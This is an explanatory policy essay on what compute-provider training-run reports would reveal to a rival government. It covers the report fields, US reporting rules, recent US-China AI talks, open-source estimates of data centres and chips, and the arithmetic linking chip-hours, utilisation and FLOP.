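# What training-run reports would reveal to a rival government

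## What a training-run report contains and who would receive it

In a training-run report, a compute provider tells an authority how much computing a large AI training job used, when and where it ran, and for which customer. The idea comes from efforts to regulate the most powerful AI models. Building one takes so many expensive chips that few organisations can do it, and the owners of those chips already keep records of who uses them. US officials drafted reporting rules on this basis in 2023 and 2024. Some proposals for international agreements would have governments exchange the reports, or give them to a shared body, so that each country could check what the others were building.

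No governments exchange training-run reports today. One objection to starting is that a rival could learn things that have little to do with checking compliance, such as how fast a country's best labs are progressing or which data centres they depend on. The strength of this objection depends on what the reports contain and who can read them.

### Training runs and the firms that host them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how wrong its output is and adjusting the numbers slightly. A training run is this whole computation, and for a large model it usually lasts weeks or months. Thousands of specialised chips share the work and exchange results over fast networks. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The largest runs need more than 10^26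 of them (a one followed by 26 zeros). After training, the developer can use the model to answer users' questions. This stage, called inference, also needs chips, often in the same buildings.

A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable models of its time. Examples include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Some labs own their data centres, but many rent from compute providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses that term for any firm that makes computing available for AI, deliberately including firms that mostly supply themselves, such as Meta. Otherwise, a lab with its own chips could escape a reporting duty by calling its training internal use. The paper's list of the largest providers includes Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so both the United States and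 China have firms that could file reports.

A provider can report on a run without looking inside it, mostly because its billing records show which customer rented which machines, how many and for how long. It also monitors its own hardware, and large-scale training looks different from most other work from outside. Training keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, constantly exchanging data, while the load from inference rises and falls with the number of people using a product. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use this kind of information to tell training from inference and work out how much computing a job consumed. Providers could not establish what data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to its code and data.

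According to the same paper, making the classification reliable when a customer tries to disguise a run is an unsolved problem. A lab could also split one run between several providers, each of which would see only part of it. Still, the arrangement has many precedents. Banks report suspicious payments and airlines keep passenger records, and in both cases the government gets its information from a business that had to collect most of it anyway.

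### The fields of a report

Two American texts come closest to a template. The first, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any current or planned training of "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security. Companies also had to describe how they protected the training process and the finished model, and share the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own definitions, these requirements applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, housed in a single data centre and connected by a fast network, had to report its existence, location and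 total computing power.

Most of the reporting duties fell on the labs and the owners of clusters. In their role as cloud providers, firms had to report only on foreign customers, and Commerce proposed detailed rules for this separately in January 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to also keep records on domestic customers developing frontier AI, which would give the government a second source to compare with the labs' reports.

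The other text is a rule that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024 to implement the order's main reporting duty. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of large clusters and training runs above 10^26 operations, including any planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent each company questions to answer within 30 days.

Neither the order nor the rule is in force. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce had not finalised the rule by then. The bureau ran a pilot survey in 2024, but the regular quarterly reports never began.

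A report based on these texts would have about six fields. The table lists them alongside an invented example used from here on. In the example, 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2×10^15 FLOP per second, run for 90 days at one site for one customer.

| Field | Nearest American requirement | Specimen entry |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Identity of a foreign cloud customer | One frontier lab, by name |
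| Chips | Total computing power of each large cluster | 20,000, each with a peak of 2×10^15 FLOP per second |
| Amount of computing | Training above 10^26 operations | 43.2 million chip-hours |
| Start and end dates | Training under way or planned | 90 days without a break |
| Site | Location of each large cluster | One data centre |
| Stated purpose | None directly, though biological models had a lower threshold | Training a new general-purpose model |

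Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, here 20,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days. If the chips ran at peak speed throughout, the specimen run would use about 3.1×10^26 FLOP. Real runs achieve only a fraction of peak speed, called utilisation, and the report does not currently include that figure.

The specimen also shows that what must be reported depends heavily on where a rule sets its thresholds. A cluster of exactly this size has a combined peak of 4×10^19 operations per second, well under the order's threshold for clusters, so its owner would not have had to report it. But the training run would have crossed the 10^26-operation threshold if the chips averaged at least about a third of their peak speed.

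Removing one field from a report does not always hide it, because several fields are linked by simple arithmetic. Suppose a censor removes the number of chips but leaves the chip-hours and the dates. The reader can divide 43.2 million chip-hours by the 2,160 hours in 90 days to recover the figure of 20,000 chips. If the censor removes only the dates, the reader can still calculate the length of the run, though not when it took place. To hide any one of these quantities, the censor has to blur or remove at least one more.

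### Three routes for a report

A report like the specimen could travel in three ways, and the exposure differs a great deal between them.

The report could stay with the home government. Under the American texts, companies would report to Commerce, and no foreign government would have any claim to the information. A rival would see it only if the system failed, through a leak, a theft or careless publication. That risk is real, because a single office holding figures on every large run in the country would be an attractive target for spies.

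The middle option is a joint secretariat, a technical body that both governments would help run. It would receive the reports and pass on only what the parties had agreed to share, which might be no more than a statement that each side kept the rules. How much the rival learned would then depend on what the secretariat passed on and how well its staff, some of whom the rival would presumably have chosen, kept the rest confidential.

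The report could also go straight to the rival government, which would read every field. This exchange is the simplest to set up and reveals the most. But the rival has little reason to trust figures its competitor compiled unless it can check them against other evidence.

All three, including the most ambitious exchange, would first need a domestic law roughly like the one Commerce drafted but did not finish, because a government can share only the information it has collected.

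*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what AI agreements could learn from arms control, gives the fullest recent sketch of an exchange, which it presents as a deliberately demanding reference case. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that threshold is forbidden unless its owner has declared it and it is open to monitoring. National law requires the labs, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving traces. A secretariat receives narrowly specified reports of chip use, compares them with inventories of chips and other evidence, and asks for a supervised visit if it finds discrepancies. The two countries agree beforehand on what would count as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

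Under this arrangement, each side may train as large a model as it likes provided it notifies the other, and both are less likely to get a nasty surprise. Daley thinks the bargain makes sense only if both governments expect development to continue and neither believes that a small, temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly. The harm from a panicked crash programme, which either side might launch on discovering a hidden run, must also outweigh the gain from secrecy. If a big enough lead in AI were decisive and permanent, the country in front would have no reason to sign. Daley assumes that there is room for a bargain and does not try to prove it. The two-country set-up is also a simplification, since a working agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

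What a report gives away depends heavily on whether it is filed in advance. If the lab behind the specimen declares its run before the first day, the rival gets three months' notice of a model that does not yet exist, plus the time the lab spends testing it before release. If the lab files after the run is over, the rival learns of a finished run, though possibly still before the public does. An agreement meant to give warning needs reports filed before the run. Daley makes the related point that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning.

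### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are nowhere near such an agreement. Their last official dialogue on AI before this year was in May 2024, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi decided to resume the dialogue. The two sides held the first session in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

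Later that month the two presidents met in Washington. The White House and China's State Council then published nearly identical commitments, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The two governments committed to a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November (the White House wrote "by November"), and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House used "super intelligence" throughout its text, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

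An incident channel is much more limited than an exchange of reports. It carries a message only when something has gone wrong, and it can go unused for years. Training-run reports would flow routinely, mostly about runs in which nothing went wrong. The channel's limited scope is part of its appeal. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that it requires no strategic trust, only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable to the same dangers. Still, there were doubts about whether anyone would use it. Earlier lines between the two capitals have been unreliable. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, noted that private companies had no part in the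 plan. That is a gap in an alert system, but it would make training-run reports unworkable, because private companies hold nearly all the data.

US and Chinese officials said a little more in November, but nothing about training runs. On the 10th, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.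 relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control.

The most definite result came a day later, when Bessent said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither his interview nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the round promised for November happened in any form beyond the leaders' own conversation. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

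A new American rule on advanced chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for such chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing to companies headquartered in China. Applicants will presumably have to tell Washington something about their Chinese customers, and Beijing gets nothing in return. For now, then, either government is more likely to get new information about computing through export control than through an exchange.

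### Intelligence value

The danger of an exchange depends on the reports' intelligence value, which is how far a report improves the rival's estimates beyond what it already knew, in ways that change its decisions. A report can contain secrets without having this value, because a figure can be confidential and accurate and still be of no use to the rival. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why a report must both improve the rival's estimates and change its decisions.

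Suppose a planner in the rival government must decide whether to pay for a new cluster to keep up with the lab in the specimen. The cluster costs 1 unit. Its benefit is 3 units if the lab is training on 20,000 chips and 0 if the lab is using only 5,000. Without a report, the planner thinks the two cases are equally likely. Building then has an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the planner builds, and wastes the money half the time. With a report the planner believes, the planner builds only if the lab's run is large. The expected gain before the report arrives is then 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1, so the report is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units.

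If satellite pictures and news stories had already made the planner 90 per cent sure that the lab was using 20,000 chips, building without the report would have an expected gain of 1.7, and the report would raise it to 1.8. The value of the same report would drop to 0.1.

A report also has no value for a decision it would not change. The planner who thinks the two cases equally likely might, for example, expect the new cluster to bring a benefit of 1.5 even against a small run, because the rival has other uses for the chips. That planner would build the cluster whatever the report contains, although the report would still correct the planner's estimate, perhaps by a lot.

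Real estimates are messier than this, partly because a rival can read reports alongside other evidence. Daley warns that a series of innocuous compliance figures could reveal the rhythm of a lab's experiments, and that even narrow data reveals more when combined with power consumption, satellite images, hiring and publications. The rival can also store the reports and reanalyze them in five years with better tools. So a government deciding whether to report has to guess how useful a report would be to analysts it doesn't know, using methods that may not exist yet, and it will tend to assume the worst.

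Information can be useful to the rival without harming the country that reports it. If the specimen 90-day run is smaller than the rival feared, the rival may drop a crash programme after reading the report, which both sides can welcome. The same six fields could also show that the lab depends on one data centre, which may help the rival choose a target for sabotage.

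## What rival governments can already see without reports

The planner in the earlier example gained little from a report after satellite pictures and news stories had nearly answered the question. How often real reports would add so little depends on how much a rival government can find out on its own. The best public evidence comes largely from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that estimates how much AI computing exists, where it is and who uses it. Governments can read these estimates, and presumably have better satellites and their own spies, so the estimates are a minimum for what a rival knows.

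Epoch measures computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given set of chips at peak speed. An H100 peaks at just under 2×10^15 operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic common in training, so each chip in the specimen report counts as about one H100-equivalent.

### Buildings and permits

A large AI data centre is hard to hide, mostly because of its heat. Epoch's analysts look for cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, rows of diesel backup generators, and an electrical substation. At each site they find, they count the cooling units and fans and use specifications from hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they estimate the power available to the computers, then divide by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts once its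 share of servers and networking is included, so 100 megawatts (MW) would support roughly 69,000 of them.

Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Its cooling model gave results between 77 and 118 per cent of reference figures from other evidence, though Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same data. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch first mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different kind and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of chips. The number of chips is less certain than the power, because Epoch usually has to infer the chip model from what the owner was buying at the time.

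Satellite images also date construction fairly well. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, but they are frequent and clear enough to show when land was cleared or a roof went on. Sharper commercial images can show whether the cooling fans are turning. Epoch sometimes adds thermal images taken by drones to tell whether a building is operating, a method that a rival government would find hard to copy from across the Pacific. The delay in spotting a change ranges from weeks to half a year, depending on when someone last bought an image. None of these images show whether the machines inside are training a model or answering users' questions.

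Permits reveal plans for a data centre further in advance. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and power, the owner's name and even blueprints. Many local governments put these documents online. But the plans can change, and the generators sometimes cover much less than a site's full load, so Epoch checks permits against other evidence. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

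Epoch AI now covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of power for computers. It estimates that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's operating AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The research firm SemiAnalysis also sells companies its own model of data centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

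Epoch warns that many data centres under 100 MW may escape notice and could add up to a lot of computing power. The specimen's 20,000 chips would need only about 29 MW. A rival could easily miss them if they were in a building of their own. At Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest Epoch knows of by power, they would take up less than 3 per cent of the capacity.

### Chips, accounts and the labs' own figures

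Analysts can also start from chip sales. Chip designers do not consistently disclose how many they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue and other clues, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. These estimates appear quickly. On 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, it estimated that about 800,000 of the Google chips that Broadcom supplies shipped in the third quarter, with double the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

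A chip that has been sold may not be running yet, and the delay before it runs matters more than the delay in publishing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

Sales figures reveal little about individual labs because labs often rent their chips. For individual labs, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines the labs' own statements with financial filings, press reports and site estimates. The last column below shows the top of each range divided by the bottom, a rough measure of outsiders' uncertainty.

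| Lab | Computing at end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 |

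OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its total capacity directly: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an expected 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the estimate based on capacity against one based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services. The two nearly agree for 2025, but the spending estimate is about a third higher for 2024.

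The Anthropic figure comes from a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity at 1.4 GW. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch offers several possible explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, but cannot tell which is right. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders know roughly how many chips the parent companies own but not how they divide them between the AI lab, other products and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

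Company accounts occasionally contain clues. Nvidia's annual report mentions one "AI research and deployment company" whose cloud use accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch is nearly certain this is OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

Epoch published these lab estimates in September 2026, nine months after the date they describe. Spending estimates can come sooner. By mid-November, Epoch had estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

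Much less is public about what the labs do with their chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and serving users. In 2024 research had the larger share, and most of it went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produced finished models. At Anthropic, research and training accounted for most computing expenses in 2025. These are yearly totals for whole companies, so a rival cannot learn from them what a particular site was doing in a given month.

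Individual training runs have become harder to follow too. The largest run Epoch AI lists trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), and used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch has limited data on closed models since early 2025, and Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of its models' training compute had typically been too high.

### Models, meetings and spies

Once a lab releases a model, anyone with access can test it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for putting models on a single scale of capability, even if they took different tests. The errors on such a scale are modest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 152 to 158. Testing can begin on the day of release, but a report filed before the training run would arrive months earlier. Test scores also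 don't show how much computing went into a model.

Official talks can reveal some of what outside measurement misses. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said that talking to Chinese officials is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including what has worked there and what has failed. She also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read these remarks would have good reason to say less at the next session.

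Nobody can put an error range on what officials say in official talks, because they choose what to reveal and may be badly informed. Such talks are also much rarer than unofficial contacts. After this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, for example, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* described how Chinese developers were adapting to a shortage of advanced chips.

Espionage could in principle answer any of these questions, including what a lab plans to do next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence, meaning human sources, hacking and intercepted signals, among six ways to check whether a country is keeping an AI agreement. It ranks satellite images and open sources lower, as supplements. A government can spy without the other side's consent, but the paper calls spying's effectiveness unclear, and third parties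 cannot easily check the results. Because the errors and delays in spying are secret, each government has to guess how much of the information in a proposed report the other has already stolen.

### Is China harder to see?

The evidence only partly supports the assumption, often made by people who work on this subject, that American AI activity is easier to observe than Chinese. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched public sources for large AI clusters and found between 10 and 20 per cent of China's total computing performance, about the same share as for the United States. They also tried to match the largest known training runs with clusters in their data, and found a plausible match for about two-thirds of the Chinese models, compared with half of the models worldwide.

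The details were worse for China, where official announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, and some combine several sites in one figure. The search located about 3 per cent of the advanced Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owned, compared with 43 per cent for Meta. The share was also low for some American companies, at 5 per cent for Google and zero for both Apple and Amazon's cloud business.

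Pilz and colleagues suggest that American policy made China more secretive. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to US sanctions. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. Export controls on AI chips then gave owners another reason to keep quiet, especially if they were using smuggled chips.

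Once analysts know where a Chinese site is, they can measure it much as they would an American one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a building-by-building history of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus now has about 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Here too, analysts could use local paperwork, in this case a September 2026 government notice that another building had passed a completion check.

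Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in the region has computing power equivalent to 123,000 H100s, but labels ByteDance's ownership and use of the chips "speculative". Epoch publishes the names of these two sites and its exact estimates. Pilz and colleagues were a little more reserved, asking readers to contact one of them with questions about how they found Chinese systems.

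Finding the sites is the harder part. Epoch's data at one point covered 86 data centres, of which only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). Epoch concentrates on large sites, which explains some of the difference. Future plans are even harder to determine. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated figures for existing Chinese clusters as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned ones for lack of information.

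China's official statistics are broader but hard to interpret. In May 2026, Trivium China (2026) put Inner Mongolia's AI computing at 277 EFLOPS (277×10^18 operations per second), about 17 per cent of the national total. Chinese figures often don't state the precision of the arithmetic, and H100s run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The region could have had 140,000 H100-equivalents if the figure was for 8-bit, or 280,000 if it was for 16-bit. The larger number looks more likely, because by Epoch's estimates the Huawei and VNET campuses already had about 164,000 between them that month.

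For the country as a whole, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every source of chips it could identify.

| Source of China's computing | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
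| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

ChinaTalk also published an estimate based on how much computing China's models need, which came to nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but the first estimate was offered as reliable only to within a factor of ten. A single news story, about executives accused of plotting to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, raised the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The range for the whole country is proportionally about as wide as the range for Meta's lab alone, which is poor for a national total because errors in the parts should partly cancel out.

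The largest item is chips outside China, many of them in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would answer. The American licensing rule that took effect in November may give Washington part of the answer.

Epoch AI does not yet have estimates for individual Chinese labs, mostly because it knows the American industry better, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Leaks supply some of the missing information. A transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, covered the lab's computing and training in unusual detail, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia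 and use them to serve users, not to train models. Satellite pictures could not have shown how the lab intended to use the chips.

American activity is therefore easier to observe in some respects, mainly future construction and the computing available to particular labs. The difference is smaller when estimating the size of a known site, and companies in both countries are secretive about who uses which computing resources. This difference could still affect bargaining, because the country that is harder to observe would reveal more by filing the same report.

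### Which fields would tell a rival something new

For a large, known campus, the site and chip-count fields would add little. If Epoch estimates a site at 170 MW, the true figure probably lies between about 120 and 240. An exact figure would narrow that range, but few decisions would depend on it. The same fields would be more useful for a small cluster like the specimen's, or for a Chinese site nobody has found. The customer's name would add little at Abilene but a good deal at Ulanqab.

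Outsiders can see when a building starts operating but not when a training run inside it begins or ends.

The amount of computing would be the most revealing, since it shows how a lab divides its chips between large training runs, experiments and serving users. Suppose half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were for research and development. A large run using 5 per cent of that half would have about 43,500 chips, and one using 50 per cent would have 435,000. That is a tenfold difference, while the uncertainty about OpenAI's total is less than a factor of two. A rival that knew the total exactly would therefore still know little about the size of the run, but could work it out from a report of the run's chip-hours and dates. Epoch also points out that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the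 same time.

A rival could also combine a report with its own satellite estimates to learn about work that the report doesn't cover. Suppose its analysts think a lab's campus holds 100,000 chips, give or take a factor of 1.4, and the specimen report puts 20,000 of them on one training run. That leaves about 51,000 to 120,000 chips for everything else, including serving users and running experiments too small to report. The estimate is rough, but repeating it every quarter would show whether the lab was moving chips from its products into training.

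## Working out the scale and timing of a run

Chips differ in speed, so a rival has to convert chip-hours into operations to compare one training run with another. The conversion is a single multiplication, and a report like the specimen gives all but one of the numbers needed.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the usual formula:

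FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

At peak speed, the specimen's 43.2 million chip-hours would come to 3.1×10^26 FLOP. The actual total depends on utilisation, which is not given. At 35 per cent, the run would have used about 1.1×10^26 FLOP.

Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they wait for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. Analysts who know the field could probably narrow that to 25 to 50 per cent, which would put the specimen at 0.8 to 1.6×10^26 FLOP.

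Suppose the rival had estimated the run at between 0.5×10^26 and 3×10^26 operations before reading the report. The report gives the number of chips and the length of the run, leaving only utilisation uncertain, so the top of the rival's range falls from six times the bottom to twice the bottom. A planner who only wants to match the effort may not need to convert chip-hours into operations, because the chip-hours already show roughly what the run cost.

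A recent case suggests that a sixfold range is realistic for outsiders' estimates. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) relayed the statement to Chinese readers the next day. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had earlier guessed 3×10^26 FLOP for one group of these models. In response to McCandlish's one sentence, which gave only an upper limit, Vladimir_Nesov halved the assumed number of chips and assumed a slower kind of arithmetic, reducing the estimate to about a quarter of the original (in a thread started by backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

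What a rival learns also depends on the reporting threshold. Going by McCandlish's statement, a rule that covers only runs above 10^26 FLOP would have required no report for most of these Claude models. A rival that trusted the system could still infer from the missing reports that each of them took less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

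### Utilisation as a secret

A reader can work out utilisation from a report that gives both chip-hours and FLOP. Dividing the 1.1×10^26 FLOP by the 3.1×10^26 the chips could have done at peak gives 35 per cent.

High utilisation takes skilled engineering. A lab that managed only 25 per cent would need 126 days for the same run, or 8,000 extra chips to finish it in 90. The rival would learn how far ahead the reporting lab was, but not how it achieved its higher utilisation. Erben and colleagues think utilisation might be confidential but is usually less sensitive than a model's design or the size of its dataset.

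Labs protect this general kind of information. When the independent evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

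An exact FLOP figure also gives a clue to the model's design. For every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model). For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from this rule and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6 per cent. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those.

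Dividing the specimen's 1.1×10^26 FLOP by six gives 1.8×10^25, which is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If the lab releases the model and the rival infers from its speed and price that it uses 300 billion parameters per token, the lab must have trained it on about 60 trillion tokens. From the chip-hours alone, the rival could only have narrowed the figure to between 43 and 86 trillion.

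Leaving the FLOP figure out of a report does not fully hide the run's utilisation. If the law requires reports only for runs above 10^26 FLOP, the filing implies that the specimen run reached at least 32 per cent of its peak, unless the lab filed out of caution. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would catch more runs but reveal less about the engineering behind each one, because the specimen would cross that line at any plausible utilisation.

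### What breaks the estimate

The calculation so far assumes that the chips did 8-bit arithmetic. Chips can also work with longer numbers, but process them more slowly. If the specimen's lab trained in 16-bit, at half the speed, the run used only 0.4 to 0.8×10^26 FLOP. A rival that did not know the format would face a fourfold range, not much better than its original guess. With Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which Vladimir_Nesov puts at 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, the range would be almost ninefold.

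A rival could also use the 10^26 FLOP threshold to infer the numerical precision used in training. In 16-bit, the specimen's chips would need 64 per cent utilisation to reach it, which is above the usual range. The rival could therefore be fairly sure that a lab filing this report had trained mostly in 8-bit.

| What the rival has | Size of the specimen run (10^26 FLOP) | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
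| Its own guess | 0.5–3 | 6 |
| Chip-hours, format unknown | 0.4–1.6 | 4 |
| Chip-hours and 8-bit format | 0.8–1.6 | 2 |
| The same, with a 10^26 reporting threshold | 1.0–1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chip-hours and FLOP | 1.1 | 1 |

Hardware failures are common but have a fairly small effect. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every half hour, according to Erben and colleagues, yet the failures that interrupted Llama 3's training every three hours lowered its utilisation by only about 1 per cent. A failed run is a bigger problem. If the specimen's lab threw away the first 30 days' work and started again, the finished model would have had only 60 days of training, or about 0.7×10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues want developers to leave discarded work out of a model's total, but a provider's billing records would include it.

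Training continues after pretraining, the stage that uses most of the text and teaches the model to predict what comes next. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good answers. Epoch AI explains in an article with writers from Google DeepMind that pretraining used to account for 90 to 99 per cent of the computing used in training. By 2025 the computing that labs spent on training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months. No lab could keep that up for long, but Epoch AI expected this kind of training to use more computing than pretraining soon.

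Small amounts of computing can matter too. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent. A fifth of the specimen run would be 0.2×10^26 FLOP. If a rule counted that stage separately, it would fall below the American threshold for reporting.

Labs also use existing models to write training material for new ones. Generating this synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much computing as pretraining, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. The lab can produce the data months earlier and on other chips, so the report on the main run may not include the computing used to make it. The EU's AI Act counts this computing, but Biden's executive order did not. Two governments could therefore honestly report different totals for the same training.

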